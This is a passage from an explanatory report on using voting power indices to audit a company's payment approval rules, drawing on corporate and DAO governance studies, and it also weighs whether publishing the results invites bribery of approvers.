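| L and either a deputy or the reviewer | 7/8, 1/8, 1/8 | 0.999, 0.009, 0.009 |
| L, the reviewer and a deputy | 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 | 0.891, 0.081, 0.891 |

With 90 percent approval, a deputy is no longer equally likely to be pivotal under both rules. The chance is nine times as high when the company requires the reviewer's signature as when the reviewer can replace a deputy.

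Even the ranking of the approvers can change. Under the rule that requires L and a deputy, suppose L signs 90 percent of payments and each deputy signs 5 percent. D1 is then pivotal in about 86 percent of cases, because L usually signs and D2 usually refuses. L is pivotal in only 10 percent, because usually neither deputy signs.

The findings about dummies, vetoes and sole deciders don't depend on how people vote, but they can be wrong if the auditor has missed a route to approval. A forgotten delegation could turn a veto holder into a sole decider, so checking the rule deserves more time than refining the percentages.

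The most important finding for this company is that the emergency route lets one person approve any payment, which the directors wanted to prevent. L's veto also departs from the policy, but the directors might decide to keep it. Replacing 3/4 with a more realistic figure would hardly affect either decision.

### Precedents in company and blockchain voting

Researchers have used power indices in this way on shareholders, whose number of votes usually depends on how many shares they own. *Don't Be a Dummy* (2010), an article on California corporate law, gives an example with four shareholders who own 51, 20, 19 and 10 shares. Under majority rule, the largest shareholder decides everything. If approval needs 75 percent of the shares, the largest has 40 percent of the power and the other three have 20 percent each, even though one of the three owns twice as many shares as another.

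*De Facto Control* (2017) proposes that the legal test of who controls a company use the Banzhaf index instead of each shareholder's percentage of the votes. Shareholdings of 50, 49 and 1 percent with a quota of 51 percent produce the same voting rule as the panel's. If the quota rises to 67 percent, the smallest shareholder's power falls from 20 percent to zero.

In *Minority Control*, Leech examined 444 large British companies in which nobody owned a majority. He found the Banzhaf index useful for classifying who controlled them, but not the Shapley-Shubik index. This supports using the Banzhaf index to look for a dominant approver, though companies with thousands of small shareholders differ greatly from a panel of three.

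*Shareholder Voting Power*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Georgetown law professor Jonathon Zytnick, summarises his measurements of the voting power of the largest shareholders in US public companies. Of those who owned between 25 and 30 percent, about two thirds were decisive in more than 80 percent of possible coalitions, and nearly a third in more than 99 percent. Yet Delaware law does not treat anyone with less than a third of the votes as controlling a company through share ownership alone. The size of the largest holding explained only about half of the variation in voting power, which also depends on how the other shares are divided.

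Figures above 99 percent are probably due partly to the assumption that small shareholders vote independently. If many of them react to the same news, they can outvote a large holder together. Zytnick treats voting power as only one part of control, along with factors such as contracts and relationships with managers.

The closest blockchain precedent is *Swimming with Whales* (Zhang, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which applies the Banzhaf measure to Project Catalyst, a fund whose voters have votes in proportion to their holdings of a cryptocurrency. In one example, five people hold 10, 90, 100, 200 and 600 units. Under majority rule, the largest holder decides everything and the other four are dummies. If votes are instead proportional to the square root of each holding, the largest holder's measure falls from 1 to 0.75. That person can raise it to 0.875 by splitting the 600 units between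 two accounts, which is another reason to count people rather than accounts.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no weighted voting rule of the kind they study can always keep each voter's power proportional to their holdings. Their own research project illustrates the problem, because a single large holder cast 92 percent of the project's votes when Catalyst funded it.

Madhwal and colleagues count how many of the largest delegates, who vote on behalf of other token holders, would be enough to reach a quorum, which is not a power index. In about two thirds of the 38 DAOs with a usable figure, one delegate was enough. This is a warning sign, but it doesn't mean the delegate can decide alone, since a proposal may also need a majority of the votes cast. In *The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Kitzler, Balietti and colleagues (2023) examined actual votes and found that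 in about 20 percent of DAOs, the project's own contributors had decided at least one proposal by themselves. An auditor of a payment panel could likewise search the records for payments that L released alone.

Most of these studies look for unequal voting weights, but the imagined company gave each approver one signature. Its problems came from the software and the emergency route, so L2BEAT's reviews are a better model for finding the approval rule, although they do not use a power index.

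### Whether to publish the results

An outsider who reads an audit that identifies L as the sole decider also learns whom to bribe or threaten. A criminal needs only L to get a false invoice paid under the emergency route, but would need L and a deputy without that route. *Multisig SOP*, a set of security instructions for people who share control of a blockchain account, tells signers never to reveal their role, because doing so could expose them to online or physical attacks.

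There is some evidence that the value of a vote depends on its chance of deciding the result. Rossello, Balietti and colleagues (2026), in *Voters' Preferences and the Willingness to Pay for Voting Rights*, analysed more than 230,000 votes on blockchain finance platforms. They compared the cost of buying tokens just before and just after the deadline for voting eligibility. A higher chance of being pivotal changed what voters were willing to pay by strengthening the effect of some preferences and weakening or even reversing that of others. These voters were buying votes for their own use, so the study does not show that publishing a power index leads to bribery.

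Keeping the figures secret gives little protection against anyone who knows the rule, since they can calculate the figures themselves. L2BEAT's *Stages update* publicly points out that an attacker could stop a council with a 10-of-13 rule from acting by bribing four members, or just one if all 13 had to sign. Secrecy also hides the problem from people who could fix it, such as directors who believe that every payment needs two signatures.

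L2BEAT argues that councils are hard to capture when their members are publicly known, elected, technically skilled and regularly replaced. It reports that attempts to trick council members or infect their computers have so far failed. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers a handful of councils over a few years and comes from an organisation that has helped to check upgrades. Three employees who approve payments may have much less training and support than council members.

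The company can publish the figures without names. L2BEAT's standard accepts pseudonyms for council members. The directors could receive the full results, while customers and suppliers learn only how many people must agree to a payment and how many can stop one. If the audit finds a way for one person to decide alone, the company should close it before telling outsiders about it.
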